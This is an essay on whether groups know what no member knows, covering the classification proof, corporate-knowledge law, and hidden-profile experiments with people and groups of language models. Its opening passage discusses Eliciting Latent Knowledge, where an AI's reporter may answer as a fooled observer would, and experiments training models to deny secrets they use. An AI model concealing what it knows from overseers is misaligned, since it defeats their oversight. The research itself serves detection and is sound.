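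Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, therefore tried to get the information from the AI system itself. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It chooses actions after which it predicts the camera will show the diamond in place. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera. To predict what the camera would show, the system must account for the picture, so in some sense it "knows" about the theft.

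The researchers would add a part called a reporter and train it to answer questions about cases that people can judge. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. One translates what the system has worked out into English, and the other answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the answer matters most.

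Christiano and colleagues still had no formal definition of knowledge, so they listed informal signs of it. For example, some feature of the system's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and the system should perform well because of that tracking. They thought this was enough for now, since every method they had considered failed in cases where nobody would doubt that the system knew the answer. Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50 percent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows how such proposals tend to fail. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, because a reporter that only imitates a person would ignore most of that state. But a bad reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits what the camera shows.

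More recent work relies mainly on experiments with language models. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared. They could often recover the right answer from the network's middle layers with a probe that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. In 2025 other researchers trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, and compared ways of extracting it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality within the model to report what the model knows.

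Christiano's worry about reasonable ascription applies to these experiments too. A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the right answer itself, and the researchers would wrongly credit the model with knowing it. A weighted sum is a good choice of probe because it is too simple to work out much of the answer itself. *MechELK* (2026) also intervenes on the model to check that the information it finds is more than a chance correlation. Its method finds latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of the cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive. Researchers must already know the right answers to count such cases, but in the vault example nobody knows that the diamond has gone.

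*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses that difficulty by telling a model how good its evaluator is. The evaluators range from poor to good during training, and the finished model then answers as if its evaluator were ideal. If this works, the model will use its knowledge even when no real evaluator could catch a mistake. But it must learn what an ideal evaluator would accept, using only examples judged by imperfect ones.

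## Evidence from mathematics, science, courts and ordinary speech

Most of the groups discussed so far are imaginary, such as the scientists who forgot Dr N.'s result and the thirteen copies of Helen. A philosopher can stipulate what the members of an imaginary group know, but with a real group someone has to find out. It is often hard to tell whether a real group knows anything that its members don't.

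### A proof that nobody has read in full

In mathematics, a group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the set, according to certain rules. For example, the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same form a group, because doing one after another has the same effect as some single rotation or reflection. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as the primes are of the whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

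*A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012) reports that more than 100 mathematicians worked for over 30 years on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. When they declared it complete in 1981, it filled 300 to 500 articles and 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages. No one has read all of it. Daniel Gorenstein, who drew up a 16-step plan for the proof and came closest to managing the project, admitted in a review that he had not read one particular paper in complete detail. When an interviewer asked him about this, he said that neither he nor the referee could follow the paper's proof.

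In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish three ways to know this theorem. Someone can know that the theorem is true, perhaps because an expert said so. Someone can know the proof, which involves understanding its main steps and being able to carry out most of them. Or someone can know the theorem from having carried out the proof, whether by inventing it or working through it on paper.

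Individuals can know that the theorem is true. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell compare them to people who know that the Higgs boson exists because the physics laboratory CERN announced its discovery. But no individual knows the whole proof in the sense that mathematicians care about. Perhaps a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview of its stages, and none of them could use all the techniques. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that the community of group theorists knew the proof, because its members together knew all the parts and some of them knew how the parts fitted together.

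On the cumulative reading of "the community knows the proof", the members know the proof between them, though no one member knows all of it. Similarly, if three people carry ten boxes each, they have carried thirty boxes between them, though nobody has carried thirty. The idea comes from Habgood-Coote, who argues in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour* that a group can know the answer to a question because its members know parts of the answer, as long as the whole answer is available for the group to act on. The case of the three Chicago police officers fails that last requirement, because their department had no way to put their reports together.

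This is a convincing real example of a group knowing something that no member knows, but the group knows a proof rather than a fact. Many members know the fact that the proof establishes. The example also doesn't require a group mind, since Habgood-Coote and Tanswell deny that group theorists form a group agent with intentions and desires. Lackey could accept the cumulative reading, just as she could accept that the lemonade company's employees have the password between them.

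### Whether the mathematicians knew it in 1981

The announcement in 1981 was premature because the mathematicians had only a faulty sketch of a proof for one large class, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a full proof of 1,000 pages in 2004. Experts had already reached a consensus around 1980, after conferences in Durham and Santa Cruz. They may have been jointly committed to the theorem in Gilbert's sense, but a joint commitment could not replace the missing proof. For 23 years, the community's official answer was probably true but unproven.

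Even the finished proof contains many mistakes. Group theorists distinguish "local" errors, which experts could repair with known methods, from errors that would threaten the result. No single mathematician could repair all the local errors, because they occur in too many areas of the subject. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell therefore argue that whether the articles amount to a proof depends partly on what the community can fix. They admit that no one has defined exactly which errors count as local, so a sceptic could see the word as a way of playing down mistakes.

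Another worry is that the mathematicians missed a sporadic group. John Thompson, a leading contributor, was once asked to imagine having to find a missing group, and said he would have no chance. Group theorists reply that with so many people working on the subject from different directions, someone would have noticed one by now. Most people rely on the same reasoning to know that their country hasn't gone to war this morning. The argument is good only if others are looking and would report what they found. Anyone who found a new sporadic group would publish it, but a mathematician who finds an error often just writes to the author. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that no group is missing than that the proof has no serious gaps.

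The case also raises a difficulty for Bird's view of forgotten results. Gorenstein feared that the proof would be "buried within the dusty pages of forgotten journals", and Smith pointed out in 2015 that the people who understood it were getting old. The articles would survive them, but some of the theorems the proof relies on had never been written down, and readers might no longer be able to repair mistakes in the articles. Gorenstein and others began a second version of the proof to prevent this, and eight volumes had appeared by 2018. Bird can still say that a community without these experts would know the theorem, since it is stated clearly in the journals, but it is much less plausible that the community would know the proof.

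The experts' deaths also complicate Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's own claim. Some contributors, including Gorenstein, had died by the time the last gap closed in 2004, so there may have been parts of the proof that no living person understood. In that case, they say, the community that knew the proof would have to include the dead. This is a serious difficulty for their account, which holds that a group knows the whole because its members know the parts.

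### Hardwig's choice

Large experiments divide up evidence in a similar way. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, discussed a team of physicists who published a figure for the charm cross-section, a measure of how often certain collisions produce particles containing a charm quark. No member of the team had all the evidence for the figure. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. He found the second option easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it.

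But the second option preserves that idea only by loosening what counts as having evidence. The community has the evidence in the sense that its members have it between them, and many of them couldn't follow one another's parts. If that is enough, it is hard to see why a physicist with good reason to trust her colleagues should not count as knowing the result. The first option is ordinary testimonial knowledge, like the captain's knowledge of the ship's position. The options are also compatible, since a team could know the result and its members could learn it from the team.

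### Pritchard's three kinds of social knowledge

Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, develops the first option. He holds that a person knows something when her having a true belief is due in significant part to her own abilities. It needn't be due mainly to them, so she can depend heavily on other people and still know. Pritchard then distinguishes three ways in which scientists' knowledge can be social:

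- In *socially facilitated* knowledge, a scientist relies on a colleague as an outside source. For example, she accepts a colleague's calibration readings because she knows his record and would spot an obvious mistake.
- In *socially extended* knowledge, the two have worked together so closely and for so long that his work has become part of her own thinking, as a notebook might for a forgetful person. The knowledge is still hers.
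- In *distributed* knowledge, the success belongs to the team as a whole, and in the most interesting cases no member has the knowledge. Pritchard's use of the term is stronger than the logicians', because it requires a group agent with beliefs of its own.

Pritchard applies this to the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's study of high-energy physics experiments. The teams are huge and often work in several places, and Knorr-Cetina says that no individual has overall responsibility. The physicists coordinate through steering groups, workshops and informal "meetings after the meeting". Pritchard sees why this looks like knowledge that belongs only to the group, but he thinks it may involve only the physicists' own knowledge, supported by their colleagues. He doesn't claim to have proved this, but he argues that anyone who believes in irreducible group knowledge has to show that the weaker kinds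 can't explain the case.

The demand is fair when the members believe the result, as physicists usually believe what they publish. Most of their knowledge is probably facilitated, because few people in a very large team can have the long, close partnership that Pritchard requires for extended knowledge. But neither of the weaker kinds of knowledge can explain a case in which no member believes the result. Pritchard's argument therefore weakens the evidence from physics, but not the evidence from Dr N.'s article or the police computer's unread printout.

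Pritchard also uses Wray's point that when one scientist is found to have fabricated data, the rest of the team insists that the fault is that person's alone. Pritchard takes this to suggest that responsibility for the team's findings lay with individuals all along. The inference is weak. If a wall falls down because one bricklayer used bad mortar, we can blame that bricklayer, but it doesn't follow that any one bricklayer built the wall.

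### Whether philosophers know anything together

Bird used semiconductor physicists to illustrate his conditions for social knowing. Pharr asks whether analytic philosophers, particularly those who study knowledge and metaphysics, also meet these conditions. These philosophers have journals, referees and conferences, and other fields use some of their work, but Pharr concludes that they are not yet integrated enough to know things as a community.

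Philosophers mostly write alone. They read and criticise one another's work, but each is working on their own article, whereas physicists combine their tasks to produce a joint result. For the same reason, philosophers' contributions to other fields usually come from an individual or a small team rather than the whole community.

The remaining reason is that philosophers agree on much less than, for example, physicists, who can check new work against standard laws, measurements and techniques. Pharr uses a 2020 survey of philosophers to show that epistemologists have little comparable to rely on. Among them, 37.8 percent favoured "internalism", the view that the justification for a belief depends only on what is within the believer's perspective, and 37.4 percent favoured "externalism", which denies this. Only two of the ten questions about knowledge, and two of the 28 about metaphysics,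 had an answer with more than 75 percent support. One of the two answers about knowledge was that the external world exists and we can know about it.

Disagreement is a better reason than single authorship to doubt that philosophy has social knowledge. Mathematicians could write every article alone and still build a shared body of theorems, and Pharr accepts that pure mathematicians seem integrated enough because they share standards of proof. But when a field splits evenly between two incompatible answers, its methods have not led most of its members to the truth. An individual philosopher might still have the right answer and good grounds for it. Pharr's study shows that a field can have all the usual academic institutions without clearly meeting Bird's conditions for social knowledge, though it doesn't test whether those conditions are right.

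### What a bank knew

American law has a rule under which a company can know something that no employee knows. The rule's best-known source is a case about cash withdrawals from the Bank of New England. Banks had to report any customer's withdrawal of more than $10,000 in cash. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 such withdrawals at a Boston-area branch. Each time, he handed a teller several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece and received the total in one lump sum. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it.

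In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the offence required the bank to have known about its reporting duty and willfully broken it. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this would let jurors convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court rejected the objection, and Judge Bownes wrote that companies divide knowledge among their employees and that a company knows the sum of those pieces, whether or not the employees know what the others are doing.

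This rule resembles the logicians' distributed knowledge, because the employees need not have spoken to one another. By the same rule, the UN commission in Lackey's example would have known that the birth rate was rising even without a computer. The court adopted the rule for a practical reason. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that without it, a company could escape liability by separating its employees so that none of them knew all the facts.

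The bank is not a clear example of scattered knowledge, because the jury could have found that at least one employee knew everything that mattered. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". A memo had also told all branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. However, the jury acquitted Murphy of the separate charge of aiding the offence.

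### How later courts limited the rule

Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, explain the limits of collective knowledge with an example loosely based on a 2003 case. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but not of the certification. If the company knows whatever its employees know between them, it knows that it made the statement and knows facts that make the statement false. But neither employee lied, so to convict the company of lying, a court would also have to combine two innocent states of mind into a guilty one.

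Courts have generally refused to do that:

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| LBS Bank (1990) | A company has its employees' combined knowledge, but specific intent can't be combined in the same way. |
| Westinghouse (2003) | A jury need not hear an instruction that would let it piece together innocent knowledge to find a guilty state of mind. |
| Science Applications (2010) | Collective knowledge is not a proper basis for showing a guilty state of mind under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. |
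| Pacific Gas and Electric (2015–16) | The charges could stand, but the trial jury could find that the company acted willfully only if a particular employee had. |

Courts are less forgiving if a company has deliberately kept its employees from sharing what they know. Prosecutors have also become more cautious. In December 2025, senior officials at the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. Nyquist and her co-authors, who work for a firm that advises companies, say any move to limit such theories is welcome for potential defendants, but warn that the policy could change.

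None of the cases they discuss concerns a company's AI agents. Under the 1987 instruction, a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know within the scope of their employment, so a court applying it to AI agents would first have to decide whether software can count as an employee and whether it can know anything. The court could avoid both questions by asking what the people who ran the software knew, or whether the company was indifferent to what the software did.

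The rulings are good evidence that institutions sometimes need to treat a company's information as a whole, but weak evidence about what knowledge is. The trial judge in Boston told the jury that the bank was "deemed" to know what its employees knew between them, and lawyers use that word when the law treats something as true for a certain purpose. If a company has all the pieces and never puts them together, Lackey would say that it should have known. Courts could punish that failure as negligence without finding that the company knew. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, complains that critics of the legal doctrine have overlooked what philosophers say about group knowledge, and that the law uses the same doctrine for companies of every size and industry.

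### What people say about groups

Supporters of non-summative accounts often appeal to how people ordinarily talk. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested this with 116 Yale students and faculty members approached outside a dining hall. Everyone read the same eight short stories about groups. After each story, some people rated whether the group had a certain state of mind, others whether any of its members had it, and the rest whether each member had it, on a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes").

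The researchers wrote four of the stories so that a group could have a state of mind that none of its members had. In one, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some members want punk and hate classical, others want classical and hate punk, and the association settles on classic rock. In another, a large organisation builds a space shuttle. Some people write the software, others build the exterior or handle the fuel, and nobody works on every part. Across the four stories, people tended to agree that the group had the state of mind, with answers clearly above the midpoint of the scale, and agreed much less that any member had it. Whether they were asked about the group or its members accounted for 62 percent of the variation in their answers.

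In the remaining four stories, the members all had a state of mind that the group might lack. In one, the members of an organisation against the death penalty also set up a society to discuss American history before the Civil War. People were less willing to say that a group like the history society wanted something than that its members did. This supports Kallestrup's view that a Library Committee and a Squash Club with the same members can differ in what they know. It counts somewhat against Lackey, who accepts that a philosophy department believes whatever its members all believe about hummus. But the history example is about what a group wants, and people may judge beliefs differently.

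The stories about the space shuttle and music also illustrate different things. The shuttle story fits the cumulative reading, because the organisation knows how to build a shuttle through its members' knowledge of how to build the parts. The association's preference for classic rock isn't put together from its members' tastes in that way. It comes from how the association reaches compromises, so it is more like the verdict of the three bridge inspectors. Averaging the answers to such stories shows that people don't always use a group's name as shorthand for its members, but it doesn't show which account of group minds they accept, if any.

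Jenkins and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups, and while they predicted what each would do. Regions that people use to think about other minds were about as active for groups as for individuals, though other researchers, using a finer analysis, have found that several of these regions respond to the two in different patterns. A scan of someone thinking about a company can't show whether the company has a mind. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Jenkins and colleagues wrote that their first experiment also left open whether people were ascribing a real mental state to the group.

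The study's main weakness as evidence in the dispute about knowledge is its choice of examples. The shuttle story is about knowing *how* to do something, which is easier to divide among people than knowing *that* something is true. A closer test would be to ask people whether the police department knows where the missing boy is while the printout is still unread, or whether scientists know a result they have all forgotten. If most people said yes, Bird and his allies could fairly claim that their view fits ordinary speech. Lackey could still reply that people are speaking loosely, as they do when they say a flower knows when to blossom.

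## Experiments with people and models who each hold part of the information

The lemonade company's employees had distributed knowledge of the password, but they still had to share their information and work out the password from it. Real groups often fail to do this, even when the reasoning is short. Psychologists have studied this failure since 1985 with tasks called hidden profiles, and computer scientists now give similar tasks to groups of language models.

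### One hidden profile

In a hidden profile, the facts that every member has favour a wrong answer, and the right answer shows only when members combine facts that they hold separately. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which heavy rain threatens a mountain village. Four community leaders must decide whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. They have these facts, here in shortened form:

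| Who has it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City lies across a bridge, and its hotels have supplies ready. |
| Everyone | East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. |
| Everyone | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school is usable but lacks privacy. |
| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. |
| Leader 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
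| Leader 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| Leader 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| Leader 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

Based on the shared facts alone, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But leaders 1 and 2 can work out together that water is about to reach the bridge, and leaders 3 and 4 can work out that the fire is probably blocking the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill.

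The experimenters don't tell the leaders that their facts differ. The employees with the password had an advantage, because anyone who heard "if the first character is such-and-such" could tell that a colleague must have the rest.

The example doesn't quite fit logicians' definition of distributed knowledge. The fire might have stopped the truck before it reached the tunnel, so the combined facts support North Hill as the best choice but don't strictly imply that it is.

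### Human groups

The design goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). University students met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. In one version, every student read everything. In another, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student. Each also read all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. B therefore looked better than A to every student, although the four of them together had the complete descriptions.

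Discussion could have corrected this, but the groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Memory tests before and after the discussion suggested that it preserved the students' distorted picture of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance, since a fact is more likely to be mentioned when more people know it. If each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76 percent of the time and a fact that only one knows will come up 30 percent of the time, even if nobody is hiding anything. Members also tend to recall and argue for information that supports the candidate they already prefer.

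The experiment tests sharing better than it tests knowledge, because Stasser and Titus defined the "best" candidate as the one whom most of the available information supported, which left no further fact about the candidates for the groups to get right. Other experiments used questions with a definite answer. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts they shared, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Professional training doesn't remove the bias towards shared information. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two imaginary patients to diagnose, and the teams were more likely to mention shared facts than unshared ones, and mentioned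 them earlier.

Perhaps people in a laboratory don't try very hard. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by paying group members for choosing the best candidate. They also gave each characteristic of a candidate a rating, so that members had no reason to disagree about what was desirable. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

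In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. Larger groups talked longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

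This is strong evidence that having distributed knowledge doesn't make a group likely to find the answer. Koscholke argues that the employees know the password because they would give it correctly from a sealed room, but people with a hidden profile would usually give the wrong answer. Koscholke can reply that the employees realise they have to share their information, and would probably do so. But then the sealed room tests how well the employees communicate as well as what their information implies.

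### Groups of language models

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles, and tested 15 language models on it. In most tasks, four copies of a model discussed the problem, writing a sentence or two at a time, and then each copy voted. The score was the share of copies that voted for the right answer. The researchers also gave three of the tasks to people, who met in groups of four for a 15-minute online chat and earned a dollar for a correct answer.

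| | Part of the facts, before discussion | Part of the facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Discussion helped both people and models, but neither did as well as individuals who had all the facts. About 40 percent of the people who had every fact still chose wrongly, so poor sharing explains only part of the people's low score. Dividing up the facts lowered the people's score by another 22 points and the 15 models' score by about 51 points. But the human figures come from only three tasks, so they are a rough guide to how people would do on the rest.

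GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. This selection partly explains the high scores in the last column and the low scores in the first. It doesn't explain why discussion helped so little, because they didn't select tasks by how well groups did after talking.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every copy begin by stating all its facts. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The models could therefore draw the conclusion once they had the facts, but they had failed to share facts that the others lacked or ask what the others might know. Many groups quickly agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured. Only asking the copies to share everything was less effective than forcing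 them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 still answered correctly less than half the time.

Li and colleagues then tried a procedure that doesn't reveal who has which facts. In two rounds, each copy states one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Scores on the 18 tasks rose to between 73 and 80 percent for the three models they tested. The benefit over the whole benchmark may be smaller, because these 18 tasks were unusually hard for at least one model. Without the procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3 percent on them, but 55 percent on all 65 tasks.

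The effect of other remedies depended on the model. When Li and colleagues told one copy in four to disagree with the others, GPT-4.1's score on three tasks rose from 23 to 49 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 31 percent. Discussion seemed to help less in larger groups, raising the score by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But this trend is uncertain because the tests of groups larger than four used only five tasks for each size, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

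### Newer models and real documents

The models in Li and colleagues' study, which included GPT-4.1, several versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on the same benchmark. One of them, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, is more recent but still has the problem. After an ordinary discussion in which members took turns, groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro were right 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.4 percent when every member had all the facts. The average for the 12 models after such a discussion was 26 percent.

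Babu and colleagues address this with a controller that steers the discussion without answering the question itself. At each turn, it can ask a member to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or produce new evidence, or it can call on a member who has said little. The most successful version, which follows simple fixed rules, raised the average score to 83 percent and DeepSeek-v4-Pro's score to 100 percent.

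The steered groups did better, on average, than groups whose members had all the facts but didn't talk. They can't have had more information, so the improvement must come from how they used it. For example, discussing a few facts at a time may be easier than weighing them all at once. Unlike any chairperson, the controller can also see the probability each member assigns to every answer and try out possible next messages before choosing one.

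Hidden profiles are artificial because someone has arranged the facts to mislead. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead made the problems in *TeamGym* from real contracts, financial filings, medical papers and computer code. For each problem, they looked for a smallest set of facts that settles the decision, with every fact in the set needed to settle it. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 points lower when these facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find the facts in documents themselves.

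In one test, Park and colleagues found that messages from members who had none of the decisive facts made teams less successful, although in the logic an extra member never reduces a group's distributed knowledge. The teams were working on tax problems. When the uninformed members had documents to read and comment on, the teams succeeded 21 percent of the time. When the researchers deleted those members' messages and asked for the final decision again, the success rate rose to 69 percent. The decisive facts were equally available both times, but the extra messages made them harder to use. It isn't clear whether the problem was the length of the messages or their content.

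### What happens when every clue reaches the table

A group may also fail because its members together don't have enough information. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tests this with a puzzle that has 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. A card might rule out answers K and E. Several instances of a small language model each receive some of the cards and copy the clues out in a fixed format. A program checks every copied clue against the original card and adds it to a common table. Another instance of the model then reads the table and answers.

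| Cards dealt | Average share of decisive clues in the table | Tables that leave only one answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The puzzle fits the logicians' definition better than the village does, because the clues strictly imply the answer. When the workers had four cards each, the model's accuracy was about equal to the share of cases in which the table left only one possible answer. But the rise in accuracy isn't evidence that groups become better at sharing. Three workers with two cards each have at most six of the 16 cards, so they don't have distributed knowledge of the answer. The program also collects the workers' information, which is the step at which the groups in HiddenBench failed.

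Han's result does show that a good procedure can help. With all the clues in the table, the small model beat a model almost nine times its size by 58 points, although Han allowed both the same number of calls. The larger model reasoned repeatedly over partial views of the cards and couldn't draw inferences from clues it never saw together. In other tests, a strong enough model didn't need some of Han's procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gained nothing from a rule for tracking which reports were out of date, because it could do this without help.

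The crew of the Palau followed a procedure much like Han's. The sailors reported their bearings at fixed moments, whether or not anyone found them interesting, and the recorder wrote every bearing down. No sailor had to guess what the plotter didn't know. The hidden-profile experiments therefore apply poorly to crews like this one and better to committees that start talking without a plan.

### Judges who each see one step

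An HCH tree also divides the work of judging whether an argument is sound. A copy near the root has to decide whether the answers it receives support a conclusion, though it may never see the material those answers are based on. In 2020 Ought tested whether people can judge arguments in this way.

An expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether it was true or false, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the case. Each step then went to at least four judges, who saw only that step. Some judges rated how well the quotations supported one of the smaller claims. Others rated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the smaller claims were true. If the judges rejected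 any step, Ought counted the whole argument as unsound.

Ought had 49 usable arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments, including those on simpler versions of the arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so they weren't relying on what they already knew about the films. The results for the full arguments depended heavily on how Ought combined the ratings:

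| Reject a step if | Accepted claims that were true (precision) | True claims accepted (recall) | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly the lowest rating is 23% or less | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| the rating a quarter of the way up is 50% or less | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| the middle rating is 75% or less | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the rule in the first row after seeing the data, because it gave the best recall for a precision above 0.80. Only 11 claims met the rule, ten of them true, and that is too small a sample to show that the method would do as well on new reviews. With the other two rules, the judges did only slightly better than the 51 percent they would have got right by calling every claim false.

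Judges often disagreed about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, even when it was false. Rejecting an argument because of one weak step also makes long arguments hard to accept. If judges approve each sound step 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a sound argument with five steps passes 59 percent of the time, and one with 50 steps less than 1 percent. Ought hoped that larger trees of simpler steps would do better, but the judges would have to become much more reliable for that to work.

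Some of the errors arose because the evidence was scattered over several passages and hard to fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Other parts of the review made it clear that they were older, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. True claims could also be hard to support. A review might show that a film is good by describing scene after scene without ever saying so, which left no single sentence that was convincing.

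In such cases the judges may not have had distributed knowledge of the right answer. The reviews were about 5,000 characters long, and the judges together saw only the passages that the experts had picked out. They were in the same position as Han's three workers with two cards each. If each paragraph of the review had gone to a different reader, the readers together would have had all the evidence, but someone would still have had to notice which paragraphs belonged together.

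### Dividing the checking among models

*ABACUS* (2026) divides up judgments in another way, using a fixed program that asks a language model separate questions and combines the answers. In a murder mystery, the questions cover each suspect's means, opportunity and motive. In one example, a model reasoning freely accuses Chris by reading blackmail into an old report about cleaning fluid, although the story gives another suspect, Gloria, an explicit motive for revenge. Asking about each motive separately makes such an invention easier to spot. However, one example chosen to illustrate the method is weak evidence that it works in general.

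In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models discuss whether another model's reasoning is sound. Every juror sees all of the reasoning and must tie each objection to a particular step. A juror can therefore notice a conflict between two distant steps, which Ought's judges could not. However, each juror needs room for the whole argument, a requirement that an HCH tree is meant to avoid.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, come closer to Ought's method by checking single facts. They gave groups of models medical and disaster-response problems in which one member had false evidence and the shared background also contained false statements. Their procedure compares members' claims to find the unreliable member, then breaks the shared background into single facts and keeps only those that the other members' evidence supports. With GPT-5, on one set of medical problems,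 the procedure raised the accuracy of the group's summary of the facts from 33 to 79 percent and the share of correct answers from 86 to 89 percent.

Checking facts one by one probably works better here than it did for Ought because Wan and colleagues made each false statement conflict with true facts that the group had. A checker with the trusted members' evidence could therefore catch it. The claim about high-school activists was harder to catch because the short quotations supporting it were genuine but misleading out of context.

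### Right answers and knowledge

All these experiments count correct answers, which aren't always knowledge. Under Han's hardest condition, the table never narrowed the puzzle to one answer, but the model was still right 26 percent of the time by guessing among the possibilities that remained.

Hidden profiles also can't show that a group knows something that no member knows. In HiddenBench, a group does well only if its members vote for the right answer. If the four leaders share their facts and choose North Hill for good reasons, each of them knows that North Hill is the place to go. If they fail, they hold the information between them, but none of them has drawn the conclusion. Bird would not need to call that group knowledge, because the group has no working mechanism for producing the answer.

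The failures support Lackey's view that a group's justification depends on what its members would learn by sharing. Suppose all four leaders choose East Town. Each may have good reason, given the facts he or she has. But if they disclosed everything, they would learn that the fire is probably blocking the tunnel. By Lackey's disclosure condition, the group isn't justified in believing that East Town is the right choice, even if every leader is.

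Ought's design is closer to a non-summative account. One judge finds that the quotations support a smaller claim, and another finds that the smaller claims, if true, support the main one. The method can then accept the main claim although no judge has reason to believe it, much as List's teams of inspectors could pass a bridge that no inspector had examined as a whole. But with most ways of combining the ratings, two in five of the claims the method accepted were false, which makes it too unreliable for even the true claims it accepted to count as knowledge. Ought also measured truth by the opinion of an expert who had read the whole review, so whenever the method was right, one person already knew the answer.

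Wan and colleagues tried to measure how accurately groups summarized the facts, as well as whether they answered correctly. Before the new procedure was added, groups solved 64.7 percent of the problems on average but scored 43.1 percent for the accuracy of their summaries. They then took 100 medical cases in which a group had answered correctly but its summary contained false statements. When they used those summaries to draw up broader care plans for the patients, 43 percent of the plans conflicted with plans based on the true facts.

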